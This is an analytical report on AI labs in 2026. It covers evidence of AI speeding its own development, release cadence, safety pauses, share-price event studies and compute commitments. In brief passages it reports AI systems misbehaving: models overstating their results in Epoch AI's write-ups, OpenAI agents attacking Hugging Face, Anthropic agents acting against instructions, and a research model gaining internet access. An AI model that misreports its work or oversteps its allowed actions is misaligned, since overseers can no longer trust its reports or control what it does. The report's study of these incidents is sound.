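The claim that AI can improve itself could be true whatever investors believe. Anthropic has published the most detailed case that AI is already speeding up its own development. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

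Its other tests don't rely on people's impressions. For each new release, it asks the model to make a small AI training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (Much of the 52 reflects how inefficient the original program was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number.)

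In another experiment, Anthropic's AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

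Anthropic's expectations are more cautious than Clark's forecast. The company thinks AI will probably come to do most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction. It treats a closed loop as a further possibility.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

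This finding deserves a lot of weight, because a lab gains little from saying publicly that its AI isn't accelerating its research. It is also compatible with Anthropic's poll, because by Amdahl's law faster coding does little for a lab whose experiments wait for chips. If chips are the bottleneck, the money investors put in for the sake of self-improvement does more for progress than self-improvement itself.

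Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was more enthusiastic a few weeks later. In an interview The News International covered on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He meant AI that helps build its successors, even if it automates only part of the work. The lab's progress may have picked up since October, but his remark is weaker evidence than an index the lab has tracked over time.

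In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are little evidence that they can invent one. Like Anthropic's supervision experiment, this task had a clear measure of success, so vague goals can't be the only reason the models did poorly.

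The evidence supports partial automation much better than a closed loop. AI is very good at carrying out and tuning experiments, but it was poor at finding a new method in Epoch AI's test.

This may not remain true for long. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were among the least accurate. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

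Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Their record is good enough that investors would be unwise to dismiss Clark's forecast as salesmanship, but they were predicting things like sales and test scores, which don't measure how much of the work AI can do in inventing the next model.

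## Does investor pressure speed up releases?

Of Anthropic's $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, more than 80% reportedly came from models it had released in the six months to September. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay releases, and a delay could slow its gains against rivals.

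A delay would cost less than the 80% figure suggests. When a better model costs about the same as the old one, most customers switch, so a lab that releases a model every month or two will earn most of its money from recent models. If Anthropic had released nothing in those six months, many customers would have kept paying for the older models. If a fifth of the spending on new models had gone to rivals instead, Anthropic would have lost about $2.7 billion that quarter, or 16% of its revenue.

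A fifth is only a guess, and analysts disagree about how easily customers leave. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges, which customers can cut at any time. Sacra finds that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) halves every six to twelve months. At that rate, a six-week delay would use up 8% to 15% of a lead. But PitchBook also argues that customers who have built Anthropic's coding agent into their software processes won't leave just because another model is better.

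The third quarter fits Sacra's account better. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to people disliking Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's growth slowed despite three releases in a row, so a lab gains little by rushing out a model that customers like less.

### How often the labs release models

The table gives the gaps between leading models in 2025 and what each lab released in 2026.

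| Lab | Leading models of 2025 | Gaps between them | Releases in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (August 5), Opus 4.5 (November 24) | 75 and 111 days | Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7), GPT-5.1 (November 12), GPT-5.2 (December 11) | 97 and 29 days | Had reached GPT-5.6 by August and GPT-6.2 by November |
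| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18) | 238 days | Four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to November 18 |

Anthropic's dates for 2026 come from Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Google's count comes from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The 2026 column is not strictly comparable with the rest of the table, because it includes smaller models such as Haiku and several versions of the same generation. Even so, the labs are clearly releasing models more often.

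Releases are speeding up partly because AI is progressing faster, regardless of what investors want. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a review by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. A lab progressing twice as fast could halve the time between models without cutting any tests, if testing also got faster.

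Google DeepMind is the most useful comparison because its money comes from Alphabet. It released four models in seven weeks, an average gap of 16 days at most, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has clearly been faster. Alphabet has shareholders too, but it can pay for the next Gemini out of advertising profits. A lab can therefore release models this fast without needing to impress potential funders. However, Google might well be slower if investors had never funded OpenAI and Anthropic, and this comparison can't test that.

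### Where speed cut into safety

The best-known report of shortened testing is the Financial Times's 2025 article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. It reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of the o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient, which is plausible for dangers that already have a test. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a week of testing will miss anything that takes that long to find.

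Labs have also published safety reports late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelled as experimental, and published its model card (a summary of what a model can do and how the developer tested it) about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. Millions of people may be using a model before any outsider can check how the lab tested it, though a late report doesn't prove that the lab skipped the tests.

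Some safety frameworks explicitly take competition into account. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because if a rival's model already gives people dangerous help, a second model with the same flaw may add little to the total risk. Each lab after the first can therefore argue that its own release makes hardly any difference.

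Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy went further by dropping the company's commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic had just closed a $30 billion funding round on February 12, according to Sacra, so it wasn't short of money when it made the change. There is no public evidence that its investors welcomed the revision or asked for it, though they may have.

Under both policies, the rules loosen in response to other labs' behaviour. Google's late report is also hard to blame on fundraising. This evidence is much stronger for the claim that competition weakens safety practices than for the claim that investors do.

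### Customers, staff and national advantage

If labs timed their releases to impress investors, models would tend to appear just before funding rounds. Fable 5.2 fits that pattern. Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, the day before setting a price range for its shares and ten days before they began to trade. But Google released Gemini 4 models both before and after that date, though it wasn't trying to sell any shares.

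The releases at the end of 2025 look more like responses to competitors than to investor pressure. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later. Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT, and GPT-5.2 followed on December 11. No lab can build a frontier model in three weeks, so over such a short period a rival's launch can only change when a lab releases a model that is nearly finished. Labs do much of their final safety testing just before release, so releasing even slightly earlier can cut a large share of the testing time.

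Competition for staff gives labs reasons both to speed up and to slow down. A lab that falls behind loses customers and talent, and eventually its capacity for safety work, according to the newsletter Memorandum. But in the summer of 2026, staff were among those asking the labs to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for labs to slow down together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought the petition had directly caused training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

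Concern about national advantage could also make a lab hurry, even one with no shareholders. Amodei argues against stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months.

Investors care about growth. Before Anthropic's shares were on sale, people could bet on its value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz estimates from these that disappointing third-quarter revenue cut its value by about 4%. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that its status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the shares. However, investors who want growth and customers who want a better model both push for the same release, so it is hard for outsiders to separate the two pressures, and the labs may not be able to either.

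On this evidence, competition for customers explains the timing of releases better than direct pressure from investors. Investors probably have more influence earlier, when their funding determines how many labs can afford to compete.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

The labs also held back several times in 2026, though not always by choice.

| When | Lab | What it stopped or limited | What prompted it |
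|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's skill at hacking |
| June 12 | Anthropic | Use of its two most powerful models | An order from the federal government |
| By late July | OpenAI | Model training | An attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Incidents involving its agents |
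| By September 2 | Anthropic | Model training | Its agents took real-world actions against instructions |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident |

Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview by giving the model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The restriction was also fairly good business. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic would cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs and, according to early estimates, charge them roughly five times as much as for Opus. She called the company's position "enviable", as it was ahead on capability, attractive to security customers and approaching a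 share sale. Anthropic may have given up many small customers in exchange for a few who would pay a lot.

The June stoppage was a government suspension, so it should not count as restraint by Anthropic. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points out that such a suspension is hard to tell apart from a voluntary pause, because customers lose the models either way. The essay would reserve the term "governed pause" for a decision about building the next model, made before its release. Only some rows in the table meet that standard.

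OpenAI's pauses came closer to it, since they interrupted training, but each followed something going wrong. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause. Roon, an X writer whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for the next one to come before an accident. OpenAI's next pause, in September, also followed an accident. It lasted eleven days, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These pauses show that a lab will stop briefly when it has obviously lost control of something, but they give little evidence about whether it would give up its place in the race to avoid a danger that hasn't appeared yet.

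Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because no incident forced it. It also went further than the company had led people to expect. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if its rivals did too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. In October, Mowshowitz took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later it did, and it also moved more staff to safety work.

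If Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast as a year earlier, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a delay of about three months would have then. But Rojas notes that the company is still doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers won't notice the delay soon, because Anthropic's current models remain on sale and a new one would have taken months to finish. The company announced the delay eleven days after its shares began to trade, when it no longer had to persuade anyone to buy new shares.

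Rojas reports that Anthropic has also taken two steps that affect current models more directly. It delayed the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, and it limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research, which is much less than Amodei wants the law to require.

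### Measuring the market's reaction

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay. If investors were pressing the company to hurry, one might expect the price to fall. The rise may mean that they rewarded it for slowing down.

Economists approach this kind of question with an event study. They estimate how much the shares would have moved without the news, and treat the rest of the movement as a possible effect of the news:

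expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a β of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. Researchers normally estimate both numbers from a hundred or more trading days before the event. Anthropic had traded on six days, which gives five returns from one close to the next, far too few for a reliable estimate. The best option is to set α to zero and try several values of β.

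The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day and Alphabet rose 7.4%, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026).

| How to estimate the expected return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, β = 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Nasdaq, β = 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| Nasdaq, β = 3 | 4.4% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet's return that day | 7.4% | 8.5% |

The choice of comparison matters more than the choice of β. Alphabet is a closer match than the whole Nasdaq because it also develops frontier models, but it is a poor control. It owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic's shares rise, and it might also gain from a rival's delay. Subtracting its return could remove part of the effect under study.

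A researcher would next ask whether 13% is unusual for this share. To find out, one divides the abnormal return by the standard deviation of the share's daily abnormal returns, a measure of how far it moves on ordinary days. A result above about 2 would be hard to put down to chance. If an established company's standard deviation is 2%, a 13% move gives 6.5, which leaves little doubt. Anthropic's shares are much wilder:

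- On November 27, the trading day before the announcement, they rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). With a β of 2, that is an abnormal return of 6.4% before Amodei had announced anything.
- On December 3 they rose 8.3%, by the count of 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026).
- The next morning they reached $124.17 and then fell to $114.44, all within 17 minutes of the opening, as 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported.

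If the standard deviation is 7%, which is a guess, the result for November 30 is 1.9. The move was large, but these shares often move a lot.

### Other news on November 30

Even a result well above 2 would show only that something unusual happened that day. An event study can separate the effect of an announcement from general market movements, but not from the effects of other news about the same company. There was a lot of this other news, which researchers call confounding news.

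*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. According to the Korean report, Reuters also described a weakness Anthropic had found in encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Cybersecurity shares jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. Investors may have been buying Anthropic because its AI looked more powerful, rather than to reward its caution.

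Rumours alone may not explain the price rise either. By the evening, EconoTimes was reporting that established attacks were still faster than Anthropic's at the key lengths now in use. A price lifted only by rumours would probably have fallen after that, but it kept rising over the following days.

Bargain hunting probably also played a part. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) records that the shares had fallen to $73.85 the week before, well below the offer price of $83. Some investors may have been buying ahead of the company's expected entry into the Nasdaq 100, an index whose stocks many funds have to hold. The German report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that joining the index could push the price up further.

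By Nolan's account, the announcement came before trading began, so investors could have reacted to it at once. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives an opening price of $96.63, 5.2% above the previous close. Only a third of the day's gain had happened by the opening, and the rest came over the next six and a half hours. Some investors may have needed time to read an essay of more than 4,000 words. But the price could also have climbed slowly because buyers were responding to each other or to the encryption story.

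Even if the essay caused the whole rise, that would not prove that investors reward safety. Besides announcing the delay, Amodei proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's rivals. An investor who expected those laws to hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic could have bought the shares without caring about safety. Another might have inferred from Anthropic's willingness to wait that it was comfortably ahead, or been pleased that the delay would postpone some spending. At most, November 30 shows that Anthropic could announce a six-week delay without a visible collapse in its share price.

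### What would be better evidence

A convincing test needs many announcements, because unrelated news pushes the price up on some days and down on others, and mostly cancels out in the average. If σ is the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns and a is the average effect one hopes to detect, the number of events needed is roughly

N = (2σ / a)²

Detecting an average effect of 2% takes 25 events if the standard deviation is 5%, and 49 if it is 7%. Listed AI companies have had far fewer safety delays than that, and OpenAI has no daily share price. Prediction markets on the value of private labs could provide some of the missing data, though they are less reliable when few people bet.

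Researchers should choose which safety delays to study before looking at share prices, or they will be tempted to pick the ones that went well. They should include delays at Alphabet, Meta and other listed developers, and leave out days with other major news about the same company. They should analyse pauses that follow accidents separately, because the accident is itself bad news and would hide any reward for the pause. Delays for technical reasons would make a useful comparison. If shares fall when a model is late because it doesn't work, but hold steady when it is late for more safety testing, investors are probably responding to the reason for the delay.

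Rivals' share prices would also help show whether investors push labs to release sooner. If Alphabet's shares regularly rose and Anthropic's fell when Anthropic announced a delay, investors would be treating delays as putting Anthropic behind its rivals. A lab that wanted to keep its share price up would then have good reason to hurry. If both rose, investors might be valuing a safer industry or a less expensive race.

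Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If it does so after a rival has released a clearly better model, and while its own growth is slowing, its shareholders' reaction would be much better evidence about investor pressure than the rise on November 30.

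## Compute commitments and the pressure of fixed bills

Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but unlike compute suppliers, they can't bill the lab. By November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $900 billion, nearly all for compute. Much of that is due whether or not the company has a new model to sell.

### How labs buy compute in advance

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei described the difficulty of ordering compute years before Anthropic knows how much it will earn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or may not earn enough to pay for the compute if it buys too much.

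Cloud companies face the opposite risk, since they pay for buildings and chips that a customer might not use. They therefore ask for a minimum payment. If the minimum is $10 billion and the lab uses $7 billion of compute, it still pays $10 billion. (It also means that the next $3 billion of compute costs the lab nothing extra, so a lab that delays a product can run safety tests on chips it has already paid for.)

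The terms below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Cost per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion on average | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
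| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion on average | Only after a similar breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion on average | After a similar breach, or for any capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37.2 billion at full delivery | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

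SpaceX is Anthropic's most expensive supplier per year and the easiest to leave. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the first deal, in May, was for $1.25 billion a month. Later deals will raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. From spring 2027, Anthropic could end all the deals at a cost of roughly three months' rent, or $9.3 billion. SpaceX can leave on the same terms, and it has other uses for the chips. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), it was training its next model, Grok 5, at one of the two sites it rents to Anthropic.

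Some leases run through a company that exists only to own the chips. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, describes a plan of this kind from June 2026:

1. Lenders put about $36 billion into a new company, which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged.
2. That company buys TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
4. If the chips turn out to be worth less than expected, Broadcom covers some of the loss for the senior lenders, who are first in line for repayment.

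The arrangers intended to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, though Anthropic would still owe the rent.

Amazon's deals with Anthropic show how a supplier's investment can return to it as payment for compute. Under an agreement signed in April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. That same month, Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it may choose to recover by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

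Amazon's money covers only part of the bill, so the arrangement is less circular than it looks. Even if Amazon provides the full $20 billion, Anthropic has to find at least $90 billion elsewhere. But the arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to sign a very large contract, and it lets Amazon show its own investors a long list of future orders. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of the orders Amazon's cloud business had on its books in September.

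### Why the totals differ

Anthropic's prospectus left the total for its compute commitments blank in October, so readers added up the contracts themselves and got very different totals. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud contracts and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion.

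Most of the disagreement is about what to include. The table starts with the firmest commitments in the October filing, then adds less certain ones. Parekh took the estimates for the leases and smaller suppliers from an earlier draft.

| Contracts | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $269 billion | $269 billion |
| SpaceX, if neither side cancels | $121 billion | $390 billion |
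| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | Up to $86 billion | $476 billion |
| TPUs through Broadcom | At least $160 billion | $636 billion |
| More TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | $761 billion to $786 billion |

Kahn's lower figure matches the third row, and Mowshowitz's is close to the last row. The last row is the least certain because the price depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver and how Anthropic uses it. Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of contractual obligations.

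The company filled in the blank on November 2 with a total of $895.4 billion, Rijo reports, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. The new total probably includes leases for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres while Anthropic leases the computers. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

None of these totals shows how much Anthropic could avoid paying if its plans changed. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tries to work this out, counting $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The timing of the bills also matters. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion, about half the total, by the end of 2030. The rest is spread over 2031 to 2045.

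### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's signed contracts are slightly larger by AIStockWire's count, at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most have no published cancellation terms because OpenAI has not made a prospectus public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total OpenAI must pay and how much is only an upper limit.

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July, its forecast for 2026 to 2030 was about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Part of the increase may be because the July figure also covers infrastructure. OpenAI expected to pay out $278 billion more than it took in over the same years, down from the $305 billion it forecast in May. Spending could rise while this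 gap shrank because partners would finance much of the construction.

The July plan projects that revenue will grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year. At that steady rate, sales over the five years would total about $760 billion, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure. If 2030 revenue were only half the target, OpenAI would take in about $300 billion less over the period. With the same spending, it would need roughly twice as much money from outside investors and lenders as under the plan.

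Recent news has made the revenue forecast look less secure. AI shares fell sharply on October 8 after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). A report that the company's revenue growth was stagnating followed in December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

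OpenAI also has less room for error than Anthropic. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about $1.40 for every dollar of expected revenue. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

### What a delay would cost

The SpaceX contracts alone will cost Anthropic $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter, which is about 55% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Recent models bring in roughly 80% of its revenue, or $13.6 billion a quarter. If Anthropic released its next models a quarter late and a third of those sales went to rivals, it would lose $4.5 billion in revenue.

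Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, or a profit of about $1.9 billion. If costs stayed the same, the delay would turn this into a loss of about $2.7 billion. But adjusted profit leaves out some costs. By ordinary accounting, Anthropic had already lost $567 million that quarter, so the delay would increase the loss to $5.1 billion.

| Share of recent models' sales lost | Revenue lost | Adjusted result | Result by ordinary accounting |
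|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | $1.9 billion profit | $0.6 billion loss |
| 10% | $1.4 billion | $0.5 billion profit | $1.9 billion loss |
| 20% | $2.7 billion | $0.8 billion loss | $3.3 billion loss |
| 33% | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion loss | $5.1 billion loss |
| 50% | $6.8 billion | $4.9 billion loss | $7.4 billion loss |

Losing about 14% of the sales would be enough to wipe out the adjusted profit.

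The compute contracts stop the lab from cutting its spending when a delay reduces sales, but they don't change how many sales the delay loses. If Anthropic could have cut its compute in line with its sales, it would have saved about $2.6 billion in the 33% case and roughly broken even on the adjusted measure.

In practice, Anthropic could have saved money by dropping some of the $5 billion of compute it rented at short notice that quarter, since it would have had fewer customers to serve. Dropping all of it would have more than offset $4.5 billion of lost sales. The table is therefore closer to a worst case for the third quarter. It will become more realistic if Anthropic replaces short-term compute with long contracts, which are cheaper but harder to leave.

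Anthropic can also afford the losses. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. That would cover a loss of $5.1 billion every quarter for more than six years.

A harsher test is to suppose that its sales never grow again:

- Revenue stays at $67.8 billion a year. Costs other than compute stay at the third-quarter rate, which is about $23 billion a year without the charge for matching donations.
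- In the first year Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its commitments, so it is about $26 billion short.
- From October 2027 to the end of 2030 the commitments average $117 billion a year, and the shortfall grows to about $72 billion a year.

The money Anthropic held in September would run out in the spring of 2029. With the $117 billion from the share sale, it would last until late 2030. Investors' money has therefore given Anthropic considerable freedom to slow down. A lab with $10 billion in the bank would be in far more danger from the same contracts.

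OpenAI is closer to that position. Its plan requires $278 billion in outside funding even if sales grow as it hopes, so it can't delay for long without considering how investors and lenders will react.

Some of Anthropic's other funding depends on growth, which weakens its cushion. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion more on request, including what it paid in the share sale, but it can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous year misses certain targets. Anthropic says it has beaten them so far. But a release delay long enough to hurt sales could also let Google defer some of this funding when Anthropic needed it.

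### The growth forecasts behind the contracts

In a passage Kahn quotes about meeting these commitments, Anthropic tells investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." In June, its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which means Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $83 for every dollar its customers have promised it. It is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

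To keep its compute commitments to no more than 58% of revenue between October 2027 and the end of 2030, Anthropic must increase sales by about 45% a year. That is almost the same as the 46% needed to justify the share price after the first day of trading. If sales grew by only 21% a year, the commitments would take all of the revenue in that period. Anthropic could reduce the bill by cancelling the commitments it is allowed to cancel, and it has cash to cover some bad years.

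Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so it tries to sign only contracts it could pay for even if growth were that low. This rule is sensible, but how much it lets a company spend depends on who makes the forecast. Suppose one planner thinks there is a 10% chance that sales will grow by less than 10% a year. A second planner expects AI to speed up research soon, and so sees a 10% chance of growth below 30%. Both would believe they were being careful, but the first would refuse contracts that need 21% growth and the second would sign them.

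Belief in self-improving AI can raise a lab's sales forecast in two ways. AI that speeds up research should produce better models sooner, and better models bring in more sales. And if the leading lab is hard to catch, its customers will have fewer reasons to leave, so it can count on keeping its sales. Current demand explains the near-term contracts well enough without either claim. Anthropic was short of compute in the third quarter and paid extra to get it. The belief matters more for contracts that run into the 2030s, because nobody can extrapolate today's sales that far.

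Investor belief in self-improving AI matters even more if labs want to keep expanding at their recent pace. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute each year through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that within a few years, the largest labs could be unable to increase their share of the world's compute any further. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Anyone who plans for such an expansion is therefore assuming something like self-improving AI, whether or not they tell investors.

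Commitments can also make a lab more eager to automate its research. A lab that has paid for more chips than its customers need will look for other uses for them, and AI agents doing research can use almost any amount of compute. Those agents could also do safety research, and nothing in the contracts favours either use, but capabilities research is more likely to produce the sales that pay next year's bill.

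### Who loses if the forecasts fail

If a lab fails, its shareholders lose first, but they lose only what they invested. The next losses fall on whoever paid for the data centres. A cloud company that built for the lab needs a new customer to rent its chips. If demand for AI has collapsed, other cloud companies will be looking for customers too, and rents will be low.

In the leasing plan Smalera describes, the senior lenders provide about $31 billion and the junior lenders $4.5 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying before it had repaid any of this, and the chips sold for $20 billion, the junior lenders would lose everything and the senior lenders would be about $11 billion short. Broadcom would have to pay whatever part of that shortfall its guarantee covers. Broadcom therefore stands to profit from AI's growth through both its equipment sales and Anthropic's success, and to lose on both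 if AI doesn't grow.

Nvidia considered taking on a similar risk for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. In August 2026 it cut its proposed guarantee from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). When a supplier has to guarantee its customer's debts, lenders probably don't trust the customer to pay on its own, and a smaller guarantee leaves those lenders with more of the risk.

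Lenders normally reduce their risk by spreading loans across many borrowers, but this is hard to do in AI because OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts AIStockWire tracks. Suppose a fund has lent money to ten data centres and each tenant has a 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least half of the data centres lose their tenant is about 1 in 16,000 if the ten tenants are unrelated, but if one lab rents all ten, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they all do.

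The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 Financial Stability Report that as AI companies borrow more, a fall in AI share prices could also cause losses on loans and so threaten the wider financial system. When AI share prices fell in October 2026, doubts about one lab quickly spread to other companies' shares.

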